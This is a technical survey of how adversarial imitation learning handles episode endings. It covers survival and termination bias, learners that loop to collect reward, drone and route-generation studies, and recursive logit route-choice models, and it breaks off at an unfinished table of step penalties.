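### Tests of the corrected operator

Al-Hafez and colleagues first compared the operators on a small navigation task. A point starts in one of four squares and has to reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode. The expert always takes the shortest path to the green area and never touches the red one. The point reached the goal consistently with the corrected operator, but not with IQ-Learn's operator.

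Their Humanoid test shows the mechanism most clearly because it records learned values as well as final scores. They ran LS-IQ with and without the end-state correction, limiting values to between −200 and +200 in both cases. With the correction, steps that led to a fall had learned values near −200, and the robot learned the task. Without it, those values averaged between −2 and −6, and some of the runs failed. In the failed runs, the average value of ordinary steps was close to, or even below, that of steps that ended the episode, so falling was about as good as carrying on according to the learned values.

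The size of the benefit varies with the task. Hopper and Walker, a two-legged version of Hopper, were too easy for this test to show an effect, while Ant and HalfCheetah episodes rarely or never end early. One variant of IQ-Learn performed badly on Hopper, Walker and a simulated Atlas humanoid, all of which can fall. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect reward bias. They expect less bias in a second variant, which treats every state the learner visits as a possible starting point and so lowers the values of all those states. That difference may help explain why IQ-Learn scored so highly in its original tests despite using zero for the end state.

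Across the full set of locomotion tasks, with 1 to 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ equalled or beat GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other methods. The end-state correction probably doesn't account for most of that advantage. LS-IQ also limits the range of its values and gives every step in a demonstration a fixed target of r_max/(1−γ), which significantly improved results in the paper's own comparisons. The fixed target also overlaps with the end-state correction, because it already includes the right value for the expert's endings. The navigation task and the Humanoid runs are therefore better evidence for the correction than the overall scores are.

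### Flying a drone between trees

*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) adapted LS-IQ to fast drone flight through forests. Episodes end often, when the drone either reaches its goal or hits something, and these two outcomes differ greatly in value. The policy receives a small depth image, the drone's speed and orientation, and the direction of the goal, and outputs ten waypoints for the next second of flight. The demonstrations came from a planning program that had a full map of each simulated forest.

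The researchers calculated the end state's value from the closed formula instead of estimating it through repeated updates, which was often unstable when episodes ended so frequently. They also lowered r_max for the end state from 2 to 0 and left r_min at −2. They report that with r_max at 2, the drone received high rewards for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. After the change, an ending was worth 0 in the demonstrations and −200 in the learner's flights.

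This choice again gives the expert's endings a value of zero, this time deliberately. Arriving adds no reward, while continuing to fly like the expert can still earn positive rewards, so in principle the learner again has some incentive to stay in the air. Collisions are the more pressing danger in this task, and they occur only in the learner's data, where their value is strongly negative.

In simulation, the drones had to cross 60 metres of forest from random starting positions, with 30 flights per method on each map. In the sparsest forest, with one tree per 80 square metres, RAPID covered an average of 91% of the way to the goal and the LS-IQ baseline covered 58%. In the densest, with one tree per 25 square metres, RAPID covered 58% and LS-IQ 32%. (The published table labels these numbers as metres, but they fit the distances flown only as percentages.) The two planners used the same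 network and settings and differed only in how they treated the end state, so this comparison tests the effect of that treatment more directly than the Kuka comparison does.

The comparison still combines two changes, the closed formula and a lower r_max. The baseline estimated the end state's value through repeated updates and kept r_max at 2, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The baseline also differs slightly from the LS-IQ that Al-Hafez and colleagues published, which already used the closed formula. The lower r_max may account for much of the gain. If so, a learned end-state value sometimes needs to be adjusted by hand to suit the task.

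The planner then flew a real drone without further training, at an average of 7 metres per second and up to 8.8 in a dense stand of trees. No version with a different end-state rule flew the same course, so the flights are evidence for the planner as a whole but don't show how much the end-state rule contributed.

Kim and colleagues describe two remaining weaknesses that a better end-state value would not fix. First, their demonstrations are mostly short segments sampled from longer flights, and many stop before the flight ends, but a method that learns the value of an end state needs demonstrations that include one. Second, the policy plans from a single depth image and keeps no record of obstacles it has already avoided, so in front of a large wall it can commit to the wrong side, fail to find a way out and eventually crash.

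## Grid worlds with more than one way to end

DAC gives every ending the same learned value, so a household robot that broke the mug and one that put it on the table would enter the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues tested tasks with more than one ending in small grid worlds. They argued for replacing the positive reward with the log-ratio reward and leaving the end state's value at zero, which is simpler than learning a reward for the end state. Their evidence against the positive reward is very clear, but their claim that the log-ratio reward is unbiased is more doubtful, because that reward failed on several robot tasks in later experiments.

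### Where the 0.618 threshold comes from

In the idealised case that Jena and colleagues consider, the expert's action earns R and any other action earns nothing. Suppose a learner has followed the expert's route up to its last step. It can take the expert's action and end the episode, or it can take a wrong action, correct it, and go on alternating. Both choices have the same past, so only the remaining return matters:

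finish: R

loop: 0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

Looping gives a higher return than finishing when γ > 1 − γ², or when γ is above (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The length of the expert's route does not affect this comparison. At γ = 0.99, the loop returns 49.7R, about fifty times as much as finishing.

This is the inequality from the three-state problem with the forward and finishing rewards set equal. The finishing reward was larger in that problem, so the threshold was higher, about 0.73. Lowering γ below either threshold is impractical, because at γ = 0.618 a reward ten steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

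Jena and colleagues then change one thing. A wrong action now earns −R instead of zero, as a rough model of the log-ratio reward, which is symmetric around D = 0.5. Finishing still returns R, but the loop returns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ),

which is about −0.50R at γ = 0.99 and below zero for every γ. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than copying the expert to the end, because the last step then earns −R instead of R.

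However, the proof about loops assumes that each wrong action takes only one right action to correct. Without that assumption, an equal and opposite reward for wrong actions does not rule out looping. Suppose the robot can let the mug slip back to its starting place, ten steps away. The slip gives a reward of −R, and each of the ten correct steps that follow gives R. A learner that repeated this forever would get a return of about 81R at γ = 0.99, far more than the R for setting the mug down. A trained discriminator would probably prevent this particular loop, because the log-ratio reward for an action that never occurs in the demonstrations can fall far below −R.

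### Five tasks and six rewards

The experiments used MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds in which an agent turns, walks, picks things up and opens doors. Two of the tasks end only in success. In Empty the agent has to walk to a green square, and in DoorKey it has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the square.

The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors of different colours, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, and the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift the agent has to cross a room with lava near the walls, and touching the lava ends the episode.

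The expert, a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, supplied 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. The positions and colours of objects changed between episodes. Jena and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and recorded 20 test episodes per seed. They also ran the positive and negative rewards with D fixed at 0.5, which removes all information from the demonstrations and leaves only the sign of the reward. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in success.

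| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned end-state reward (DAC) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Log-ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

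With the positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in all five tasks. Using a thousand demonstrations worked no better than using none, which is hard to explain except by the form of the reward.

The negative reward solved both tasks that end only in success. It solved Empty even without demonstrations, because the only way to end an episode quickly there is to reach the green square. On GoToDoor, its episodes were shorter than those of the log-ratio reward but succeeded less often, as expected from termination bias, but the gap in success is only two or three episodes out of 60. The gap is wider on RedBlueDoors (about five episodes) and DistShift (about seven), but with three seeds per method, even those gaps are modest evidence.

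### One absorbing state for every door

DAC scores 0.26 on GoToDoor, almost exactly what an agent would score by opening one of the four doors at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the shared absorbing state, which contains no information about the last ordinary state, including the colour of the opened door. The discriminator therefore gives the same score to the end of a successful episode and the end of a failed one. Only the reward for the last ordinary step can differ between them, and the agent receives that reward once but the end-state reward forever.

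A calculation that is not in the paper shows how uneven this is. Suppose the learner seldom opens any door, and the absorbing state is therefore nine times as common in the expert's data as in the learner's. D for that state is then 0.9, its log-ratio reward is 2.197, and at γ = 0.99 entering it adds 218 to the return, whichever door the agent opened. If the program keeps D above a floor of 10⁻⁸, the worst possible reward for opening the wrong door is −18.4. Even with that penalty, opening the wrong door adds about 199 to the return, so a learner that has not yet worked out the colours can get a high return by opening the nearest door.

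This should be temporary. Once the learner ends episodes as often as the expert, the log-ratio reward for the absorbing state falls to zero and no longer masks the penalty for the wrong door. The reason DAC did not recover in these runs is less certain. It also scored only 0.83 on DoorKey, which has a single kind of ending, so some of its weakness must have another cause. Jena and colleagues suspect unstable learning of the end-state reward. They also rebuilt DAC around an algorithm that discards old episodes, whereas the original reuses them, so the table is not a test of DAC as published.

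The absorbing state could keep the last ordinary state's description instead of erasing it, which would allow a separate score for each kind of ending. None of the runs in the table does this. The rule that Kim and colleagues took from LS-IQ has a similar effect, because it values an ending by whether the final step came from a demonstration or from the learner. Under this rule, opening a blue door on GoToDoor, which only the learner does, would have the lowest possible value.

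### Is the log-ratio reward unbiased?

Kostrikov and colleagues object that the log-ratio reward is mostly negative early in training, and the idealised rewards of R and −R show why. The average reward per step is negative while the learner chooses the expert's action less than half the time. During that period, the learner gains by ending the episode, even if the expert's route would earn more for a learner that could follow it. The proof by Jena and colleagues compares complete routes and does not consider how a learner finds them.

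The grid results are inconclusive because they test termination bias only mildly. Even learners trained with the negative reward, which is fully subject to that bias, succeeded in at least 83% of episodes. The objection also concerned a different kind of task, in which the learner should stay alive as long as possible.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) reports tests on six simulated robot tasks of that harder kind. The table gives returns for GAIL with five demonstrations, scaled so that 1 matches the expert. The second column, added for this comparison, marks the tasks that can end early because of a fall or similar failure.

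| Task | Can end early in failure | Positive | Negative | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three rewards work when failure cannot end the episode, but when it can, the log-ratio reward does about as badly as the negative reward on three of the four tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues predicted this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the label "unbiased". Wang also disputes that label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) had found much the same with a different type of discriminator in *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*. The log-ratio reward did well on HalfCheetah but no better than random actions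 on their other two tasks. In their summary they call it suitable for two of the three tasks, which contradicts their results. The two papers share an author, so they are not fully independent.

The positive reward did well on all six of Wang's tasks, but none of them requires the learner to finish quickly, so a preference for long episodes either helps or makes no difference. The results therefore don't support Wang's further conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagine. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a much larger comparison, attributes the positive reward's lead on such tasks largely to this bias and not to imitation.

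In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found that the log-ratio reward did slightly better than the positive one on robot tasks with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps. It did poorly in a set of simplified Atari games, where episodes could vary in length. They think the mostly negative rewards probably taught the agents to end their games early. The games differ from the robot tasks in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that changed only the episode length.

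Other researchers have treated the problem as real and worked around it. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, also used the log-ratio reward on a MiniGrid task, in which the agent must find its way through two or three rooms. They extended every episode to a fixed length by repeating its last step, partly because mostly negative rewards would otherwise encourage the agent to end early. Their agents came close to the expert with 40 demonstrations, but this is not evidence that the reward is unbiased, because episodes could no longer end early. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) likewise notes that the discriminator is usually right, so the average reward is negative.

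The most likely reason the log-ratio reward did so well in the grids is that bad endings there are harder to reach by accident and good ones are close. An untrained agent has to walk some way to touch lava or open a door, and the expert's whole route takes about ten steps. A hopping robot falls over without any training and has to stay upright for up to a thousand steps to match the expert. At γ = 0.99, ten more steps at −R add up to −9.6R, and a thousand add up to almost −100R, so an untrained hopper has much more to gain by falling.

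The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also affects performance. On BipedalWalker, Wang found that the log-ratio reward did very well with an algorithm that reuses old episodes and poorly with one that discards them. If the reward had a fixed bias towards ending episodes, changing the algorithm should not have made so much difference. The result fits better with a bias that is strongest early in training and that some algorithms overcome.

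### Searching for better reward functions

Besides the three common reward formulas, Wang tried five others, all simple functions of D. Three of them (D itself, its square and its square root) lie between 0 and 1 and did about as well as the positive reward on all six tasks. The function e^D did much worse, with a return of −0.01 on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d, even though it is always positive. Its values run only from 1 to 2.7, so the least expert-like step still gets more than a third of the highest reward. Wang suspects that this damages early training. A positive reward evidently has to fall close to zero for bad steps if the learner is to learn more than how to stay alive.

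An earlier method, *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), automated part of the choice. Different reward formulas correspond to different divergences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. *f-GAIL* trains a neural network to represent the divergence, adjusting it along with the discriminator to maximise the measured gap. On a walking task, its policies reached 80–95% of the expert's return, against 30–70% for GAIL and a related method with fixed divergences.

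*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* points out that the link between reward formulas and divergences holds only if all episodes have the same length. Searching over divergences therefore does not address the value of ending an episode. The *f-GAIL* experiments could not have revealed this omission, because none of their six tasks ends in success.

Chirra and colleagues searched more widely and used a language model to propose the formulas. Their procedure starts with four known reward functions, including the positive, negative and log-ratio rewards, and then repeats the following steps.

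1. Pick pairs of functions from the current collection and give them to the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as program code with their scores.
2. Ask the model to write new functions that combine or improve on each pair.
3. Train a policy with each new function and measure how far its behaviour is from the demonstrations.
4. Keep the functions with the smallest distances.

The search tested 200 candidates in three hours, all on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. With x standing for the log-ratio reward, the winner was

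r = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1),

which in terms of D is D³/(D² + (1−D)²). It always lies between 0 and 1. At D = 0.9 it gives 0.89, at D = 0.5 it gives 0.25, and at D = 0.1 only about 0.001. The positive reward gives 0.105 at D = 0.1, so the new function almost eliminates the payment for steps that look nothing like the expert's.

The new reward improved the normalised return by 12.5% over GAIL on the game used for the search. It also beat the known functions on two other games, Asterix and Breakout. It had the best average score on the robot tasks, although the log-ratio reward had a slightly higher median. A second search on the same game produced functions of very similar shape, so the result does not appear to be due to chance.

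Success on these tasks is limited evidence about looping. Episodes of the three games vary in length, but they end when the player loses, so most of what the expert does is stay alive. The robot episodes had a fixed length. Chirra and colleagues had tried fixing the length of the games too, but dropped the idea because performance fell sharply. Nothing in such a game would lead a search to reject a function with survival bias, and the winning function can never be negative.

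The new function would help with some loops but not others. In the example of the robot holding the mug above the table, hovering had D = 0.1 and setting the mug down had D = 0.9. Hovering for one more step would now earn 0.001 and lose 0.009 to discounting, so the robot would set the mug down. It would delay again if D for hovering rose above about 0.18. In the three-state problem, D for the forward step stays at 0.5 however often the learner repeats it, so each repeat earns 0.25. Looping forever from s2 then returns 12.4 at γ = 0.99, while finishing returns at most 1.

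## Synthetic vehicle routes that circle the road network

Traffic planners want to know how every vehicle moves through a city, but most data sets cover only some vehicles, and the records can expose individual drivers. Synthetic routes that follow the same patterns as real ones would help with both problems. Choi, Kim and Yeo (2020), in *TrajGAIL*, tried to generate such routes with GAIL, but the standard method produced very long routes with many loops. They attributed this to longer routes collecting more reward with no penalty for length.

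### A trip as a series of turns

Choi and colleagues leave out timing and treat a trip as a sequence of links, which are stretches of road between two intersections. Two extra symbols mark the start and end of the trip. At the end of each link, the policy chooses one of four actions: Straight, Left, Right or Terminate. These are enough because the study's road networks are grids. A lookup table then gives the next link, and the trip ends when the policy chooses Terminate.

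The paper labels real trips 0 and generated trips 1 and uses the reward −ln D. If D instead denotes the probability that a step came from a real driver, the reward is −ln(1−D), which is always positive. Every turn therefore receives a positive reward, while Terminate receives one only once per trip.

The discount factor is 0.95, lower than in most of the robot experiments, and the discount weights of an endless trip add up to 20. If the learner matches the real drivers, D is 0.5 everywhere and each action earns 0.693. Terminating then returns 0.693, while driving on forever returns 13.9. Even if the discriminator rated every turn as 90% likely to be the learner's, endless driving would return 2.1, and Terminate would need a D of about 0.88 to match it. (These returns follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in it.)

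Loops are also harder to detect in street networks than in the three-state problem, where every loop included a backward step that the expert never took. A vehicle can circle a city block by turning right four times, and at each corner many real drivers make the same turn on their way somewhere else. Standard GAIL scores one link and one turn at a time, so it cannot directly detect the lap. It can lower D for those turns only once they make up a larger share of the learner's steps than of real drivers' steps.

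DAC's learned end-state reward would be less effective here too, because its advantage depends on the detour containing a step unlike the expert's.

### Why Choi and colleagues chose the visit history

They name three possible remedies. The program could give a negative reward for each link visited, or it could add the number of links visited so far to the state. They prefer the third option, which is to give the model the whole sequence of links so that it can learn that visiting the same link repeatedly is unrealistic.

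The first two remedies are simpler but less specific. A penalty per link applies equally to a vehicle on a long trip across town and one going round a block. A link counter lets the model learn that trips of 200 links are unrealistic, but it can't distinguish a direct trip of 20 links from one that includes two laps.

Choi and colleagues also use the history because the links a driver has already taken give a clue to the destination, which may differ between two drivers on the same link. Origin, destination, trip purpose and traffic all affect the next turn, but a state that listed all of them would be too large to work with. The researchers therefore treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the learner can't see the full state and has to estimate it from what it has observed.

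A recurrent neural network makes this estimate. It processes the links in order and updates a running summary, a list of numbers, after each one. TrajGAIL has three such networks, each trained separately. The policy's network turns its summary into probabilities for the four actions. The value estimator's network predicts the return from taking a given action after a given sequence of links. The discriminator's network estimates whether the sequence and the action that follows it came from a real driver. Choi and colleagues keep the networks separate because each task may need different information. For example, the discriminator might rely more on the trip's length, and the policy more on the current position.

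The discriminator's memory matters most for preventing loops. If only the policy had memory, a second lap of the block would still bring as much reward as the first. A discriminator with memory can judge the second lap as part of a longer sequence, one that few or no real drivers produced. D can then fall close to zero for that lap and every link after it, leaving almost no reward for driving on. The policy and the value estimator also need memory, because otherwise they have to treat the second visit to a link exactly like the first.

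Memory does not fully remove survival bias, because the reward is still positive and the end of a trip is still worth zero. Suppose half of the real drivers who have followed the same route to a certain link stop there, and the other half take ten more actions. If D is 0.5 throughout, stopping returns 0.693 and continuing returns 5.56. Both trips are realistic, but the learner gains by choosing the longer one until the discriminator raises the reward for stopping.

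### Simulated traffic and Seoul taxis

The researchers tested TrajGAIL on simulated and real trips. They generated the simulated trips with the traffic simulator AIMSUN, using three patterns of demand on a small grid: one with a single origin and destination, and two with 12 entry links and 12 exit links. For each pattern they used five rules for how drivers choose routes, with 20,000 trips per data set. For the real data, recording devices in taxis in the Gangnam district of Seoul logged 59,553 passenger trips on 1 January 2018. The paper lists 41,687 of these as training trips and 9,866 as test trips, which leaves 8,000 unaccounted for. The second number is probably a misprint for 17,866.

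The first of the four baselines is a Markov chain that picks each link according to how often real drivers went there from the current link. The second is a recurrent network that predicts the next link from all the previous ones, with no discriminator or reward. The other two are versions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that finds a reward under which the learner behaves like real drivers on average. One version matches how often drivers visit each link, and the other matches how often they make each turn from each link.

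Each model generated 20,000 trips. Choi and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare how often each complete route occurred in the generated and real data. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no routes. The ranges in the table cover the five route-choice rules.

| Model | One origin and destination | Many, main flow one way | Many, main flow both ways | Gangnam taxis |
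|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 0.00–0.09 | 0.28–0.38 | 0.30–0.38 | 0.470 |
| Recurrent network | 0.02–0.06 | 0.17–0.28 | 0.18–0.30 | 0.482 |
| Maximum entropy, links | 0.06–0.24 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.710 |
| Maximum entropy, turns | 0.05–0.07 | 0.38–0.46 | 0.40–0.50 | 0.556 |
| TrajGAIL | 0.03–0.09 | 0.18–0.22 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.423 |

TrajGAIL had the lowest distance in nine of the ten simulated data sets with many origins and destinations. With a single origin and destination, it had the lowest distance in only two of five data sets and the highest in one, though nearly all the models did well there. Its lead on the taxi data is modest, and its distance of 0.423 is still large. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the many rare routes in the taxi data. Comparing two random samples of real trips would show how much of the distance is due to chance.

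The number of unknown routes, which are generated routes that never occur in the real data, is more informative about loops. TrajGAIL produced 181 in its 20,000 trips, while each of the other models produced more than 2,000. Any trip with a loop that no real taxi made would count as unknown, so at most 0.9% of TrajGAIL's trips can have contained such a loop. This is good evidence that the trained model rarely circles.

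The comparison is much weaker evidence that memory stopped the looping, because it does not include standard GAIL. The researchers mention that standard GAIL looped in their own experiments, but they give no loop count or average trip length. They also did not test the link penalty or the link counter. The closest baseline is the recurrent network, which has memory but no discriminator, so its results indicate what adversarial training adds to memory. Testing whether memory fixes adversarial training would require running GAIL without the recurrent networks. In the conclusion, the researchers also describe ordinary generative adversarial networks as prone to excessive lengths and loops, but the baselines do not include one.

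Some of the baselines' unknown routes may well have been loops, even though the baselines weren't rewarded for length. A Markov chain can join four common right turns into a lap because the probability of each turn doesn't depend on the earlier ones. If a quarter of drivers turned right at each corner of a block, one simulated vehicle in 256 would go all the way round. So loops from standard GAIL don't prove that the reward is the only cause.

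### Loops with the log-ratio reward

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) applied AIRL, whose log-ratio reward can be negative, to taxi trips on a Shanghai road network of 712 links. In preliminary tests, generated trips took a very long time to reach their destinations or looped without ever arriving. The researchers had removed trips that visited links repeatedly from the demonstrations, so the learner can't have picked up the looping from them.

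The paper attributes the circling to a reward that depended only on the current link and the direction of travel, not on the destination. Drivers on the same link turn different ways because they are going to different places. A policy without the destination as an input can only learn an average of those turns. Because a trip ended only when the vehicle reached one particular link, arriving was largely a matter of luck, and trips could run long even without a reward for length.

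The form of AIRL's discriminator may have contributed to the looping. It computes D as e^f/(e^f + π), where f is a learned score and π is the policy's probability of the action it took. The log-ratio reward equals f − ln π. Before training, f is near zero, so a step at an intersection with three equally likely exits earns about ln 3, or 1.10. The reward starts out positive at every step, the opposite of the early bias that Kostrikov and colleagues warned about. The incentive to keep driving should fade as the discriminator learns lower scores for the generated trips, but the paper does not report reward values that would show how long it lasted.

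The fix was to give the policy and the discriminator information about the destination, such as the length of the shortest path to it and the number of turns on that path. With these inputs the method generally worked, and it predicted routes better than the standard transport models in the comparison. Some of this success is due to Dijkstra's algorithm, a conventional route planner, which calculated the shortest paths in advance. A version of GAIL with the same inputs did nearly as well, but the paper appears to use the log-ratio reward throughout, so that result does not test the positive reward.

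Occasional endless trips would not show up in the published scores. One of the main measures is the number of edits needed to turn a generated route into a real one, divided by the length of the real route and capped at 1. So a trip that circled for hours would score no worse than a short trip down entirely wrong streets.

### Timeouts and detours in newer route generators

More recent work reports measures that overlap with looping. Huang, Sun and Yu (2026), in *Looking Ahead and Back*, describe FORESIGHT, a generator that receives a destination and predicts up to 64 steps ahead before choosing each turn. It learns by predicting real routes and has no discriminator. The program lets it stop only at the destination and cuts off any trip still running after 256 steps.

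Huang and colleagues tested one version that sees all the links visited so far and another that sees only the start, the current position and the destination. The second version ran out of steps on 2.8% of trips in Porto and 5.1% in San Francisco. Its average trip was around 50 links long, and the trips that ran out of steps were about five times as long. In San Francisco, including these trips raised the average of one error measure, the total distance between matched points on the generated and real routes, from 13.8 km to 22.9 km.

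The version with the full history did much better on that measure in San Francisco, at 11.0 km, and somewhat better in Beijing, but slightly worse in Porto. Huang and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled test of history length. Their timeout rates are also an imperfect count of loops, because a vehicle can circle a block twice and still arrive, or wander for 256 steps without crossing its own path.

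*TrajDLM* (2026) compares the length of each generated route with the shortest path between the same two points. The median ratio was 1.02 in Beijing, 1.06 in Porto and 1.05 in San Francisco, so a typical route is close to direct. These medians don't rule out a small share of very long trips, because even 5% of vehicles circling endlessly would barely change them.

*Reconstructing Movement from Sparse Samples* (2026), which reconstructs routes from sparse location data, uses more direct measures. It counts how often a route reuses the same stretch of road, how often it returns to the same street, and how many closed shapes it forms. Roundabouts produce some loops in real driving, so the counts for generated trips are most useful when compared with those for real trips. Applying these measures to standard GAIL and TrajGAIL would supply the figures missing from the 2020 paper.

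### Cycles in transport route-choice models

Transport researchers encountered a version of this problem without adversarial training. Their recursive logit model describes a trip as a series of link choices. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, explain that at each link the traveller chooses the next one based on the sum of its utility, a random term and the expected utility of the rest of the trip. Utility corresponds to reward in imitation learning. The destination is an absorbing state with no further utility, so its value is zero, as in standard imitation learning code. The model is mathematically equivalent to the original maximum entropy method, a version of which served as a baseline for TrajGAIL.

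The modeller, however, normally gives driving negative utility. For example, *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations* (2022) assumes that every link has negative utility except the artificial link representing the destination. Arriving, which has zero utility, is then better than driving on, as in Sutton and Barto's maze.

Negative utilities reduce looping but don't forbid it. On a network with cycles, the number of possible routes is infinite, and as *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes, the standard model spreads probability over all of them. A route's probability is proportional to e^v, where v is the sum of its link utilities. If one lap of a block has utility v_lap, each extra lap multiplies the route's weight by w = e^(v_lap). The total weight of all the routes that differ only in their number of laps is then proportional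 to

1 + w + w² + w³ + … = 1/(1 − w),

which is finite only if w is below 1, and therefore only if v_lap is negative.

With more than one cycle, the utilities have to be lower still. Suppose a traveller can go round either of two blocks from the same intersection, any number of times and in any order. The sum stays finite only if the two weights add up to less than 1. At a utility of −0.5 per lap, each weight is 0.61 and the total is 1.21, so the model has no solution even though every lap has negative utility. At −1 per lap, the total is 0.74 and a solution exists, but the average traveller makes 2.8 laps before leaving. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) uses a similar network with two cycles to show that a solution may not exist. A solution always exists if the network has no cycles.

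For a whole city, the program stores the weight of every permitted move from one link to the next in a matrix, M. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (Oyama, 2022) gives the general condition that the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, must be below 1. The corresponding quantity in the two-block example is the sum w₁ + w₂.

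Recursive logit usually has no discount factor, so when cycles are too attractive, the calculation fails and the modeller notices. Oyama points out that a discount factor below 1 guarantees a finite solution. This helps explain why the fault is easier to overlook in GAIL. At γ = 0.95, driving in circles forever has an ordinary-looking value of 13.9, and training continues normally towards a policy that loops.

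Earlier transport studies often avoided the breakdown by including only features that make a link less attractive, such as distance or travel time, and by adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns. These measures do not always work, because estimation tries many parameter values and fails if it reaches one for which the model has no solution. Oyama simulated trips on a small standard network where length made a link less attractive and capacity made it more attractive. The model had a solution at the true parameter values, but the usual estimation method failed on all ten samples.

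Oyama's remedy is to limit the number of links in a trip. The state consists of the current place and the number of choices made so far, and a traveller may be at a place only if enough steps remain to reach the destination. Because the count always rises, no state can occur twice, and the program can calculate the values backwards from the last permitted step. This method recovered the true parameters in all ten samples.

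Oyama's state includes the same counter that Choi and colleagues suggested as their second remedy, but Oyama combines it with a hard limit and a known destination. TrajGAIL has neither, so Oyama's results do not show that a counter alone would have stopped TrajGAIL's vehicles from circling. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) handles limits on travel time or energy in a similar way. It extends the state with the information needed to check the limit, so that the next choice again depends only on the current state.

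Oyama also tested the method on 410 walks in central Yokohama to find out whether people prefer streets with visible greenery. They do, although extra distance makes a green street less attractive. Estimation of the standard model failed from all 41 sets of starting values Oyama tried and worked only when it started from the limited model's estimates. On walks held back from the estimation, the limited model gave the real routes about 31% more probability on average. Oyama attributes this to the standard model assigning probability to long detours and loops.

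The limit also excludes some real trips. At the tightest setting, an average of 22% of the held-out walks were longer than the model allowed. The estimates of the walkers' preferences changed with the limit too, so setting it to prevent loops also affects those estimates.

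## One city block: how long trips become under each remedy

Choi and colleagues named three ways to stop vehicles from circling (a penalty per link, a link counter and the full visit history) but tested only the last. A road network of a single block is small enough to calculate the effect of each remedy. The example below is not from their paper, and its figures assume a discriminator that is always optimal for the current data.

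### The block and its balance point

Four one-way links form a loop around a block. Every real trip starts on a random link and covers three links. At the end of each link, the driver either continues to the next link or ends the trip, so a real trip has two decisions to continue and one to end. The discount factor is 0.95, as in TrajGAIL.

A memoryless discriminator receives only the current link and the decision. The four links are interchangeable, so all it can learn about real drivers is that they continue in 2/3 of their decisions and end in 1/3. Suppose the learner is also memoryless and continues with probability q. Its trips average 1/(1−q) links, and "continue" makes up a share q of its decisions. The formula D = (expert's share)/(expert's share + learner's share) then gives these rewards:

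| Reward | For continuing, r_go | For ending, r_end |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | ln(1 + 2/(3q)) | ln(1 + 1/(3(1−q))) |
| Negative | −ln(1 + 3q/2) | −ln(1 + 3(1−q)) |
| Log-ratio | ln(2/(3q)) | −ln(3(1−q)) |

Continuing to the next link leaves the learner in an equivalent position, like the robot that hovers above the table for one more step. The two choices are therefore equally good when

r_go = (1 − γ) × r_end = 0.05 × r_end.

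As q rises, the reward for continuing falls and the reward for ending rises. Each formula therefore has exactly one balance point, and training pushes the learner towards it from either side.

### Trip lengths under the three rewards

Under the positive reward, the learner earns at least ln(5/3), or 0.511, for continuing, even when it almost never stops. It has to earn twenty times as much for ending, about 10.2, which happens only when it ends once in about 82,000 decisions. The average trip is then about 82,000 links long, or more than 20,000 laps of the block.

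The log-ratio reward balances at q = 2/3, where both rewards are zero and the average trip is three links, as in the real data. The negative reward balances at q = 0.047, where about 95% of trips end after one link and the average trip is 1.05 links.

The figure of 82,000 links is very sensitive to the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 it falls to about 500. At γ = 0.99 ending a trip would need a reward of 51, above the cap of 18.4 set by keeping 1 − D above 10⁻⁸. At γ = 0.95 this floor leaves the balance point in place, but any floor above about 0.00004 removes it, and the learner then gains by never stopping. Even at the balance point, a batch of 20,000 sampled decisions would usually contain no endings, so in practice trips would run until the program's time limit.

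### How exact a step penalty has to be

A step penalty c changes the balance condition to r_go − c = 0.05 × (r_end − c). With the positive reward, the average trip length falls as follows:

| Penalty per step | Average trip, in links |
|---|---|
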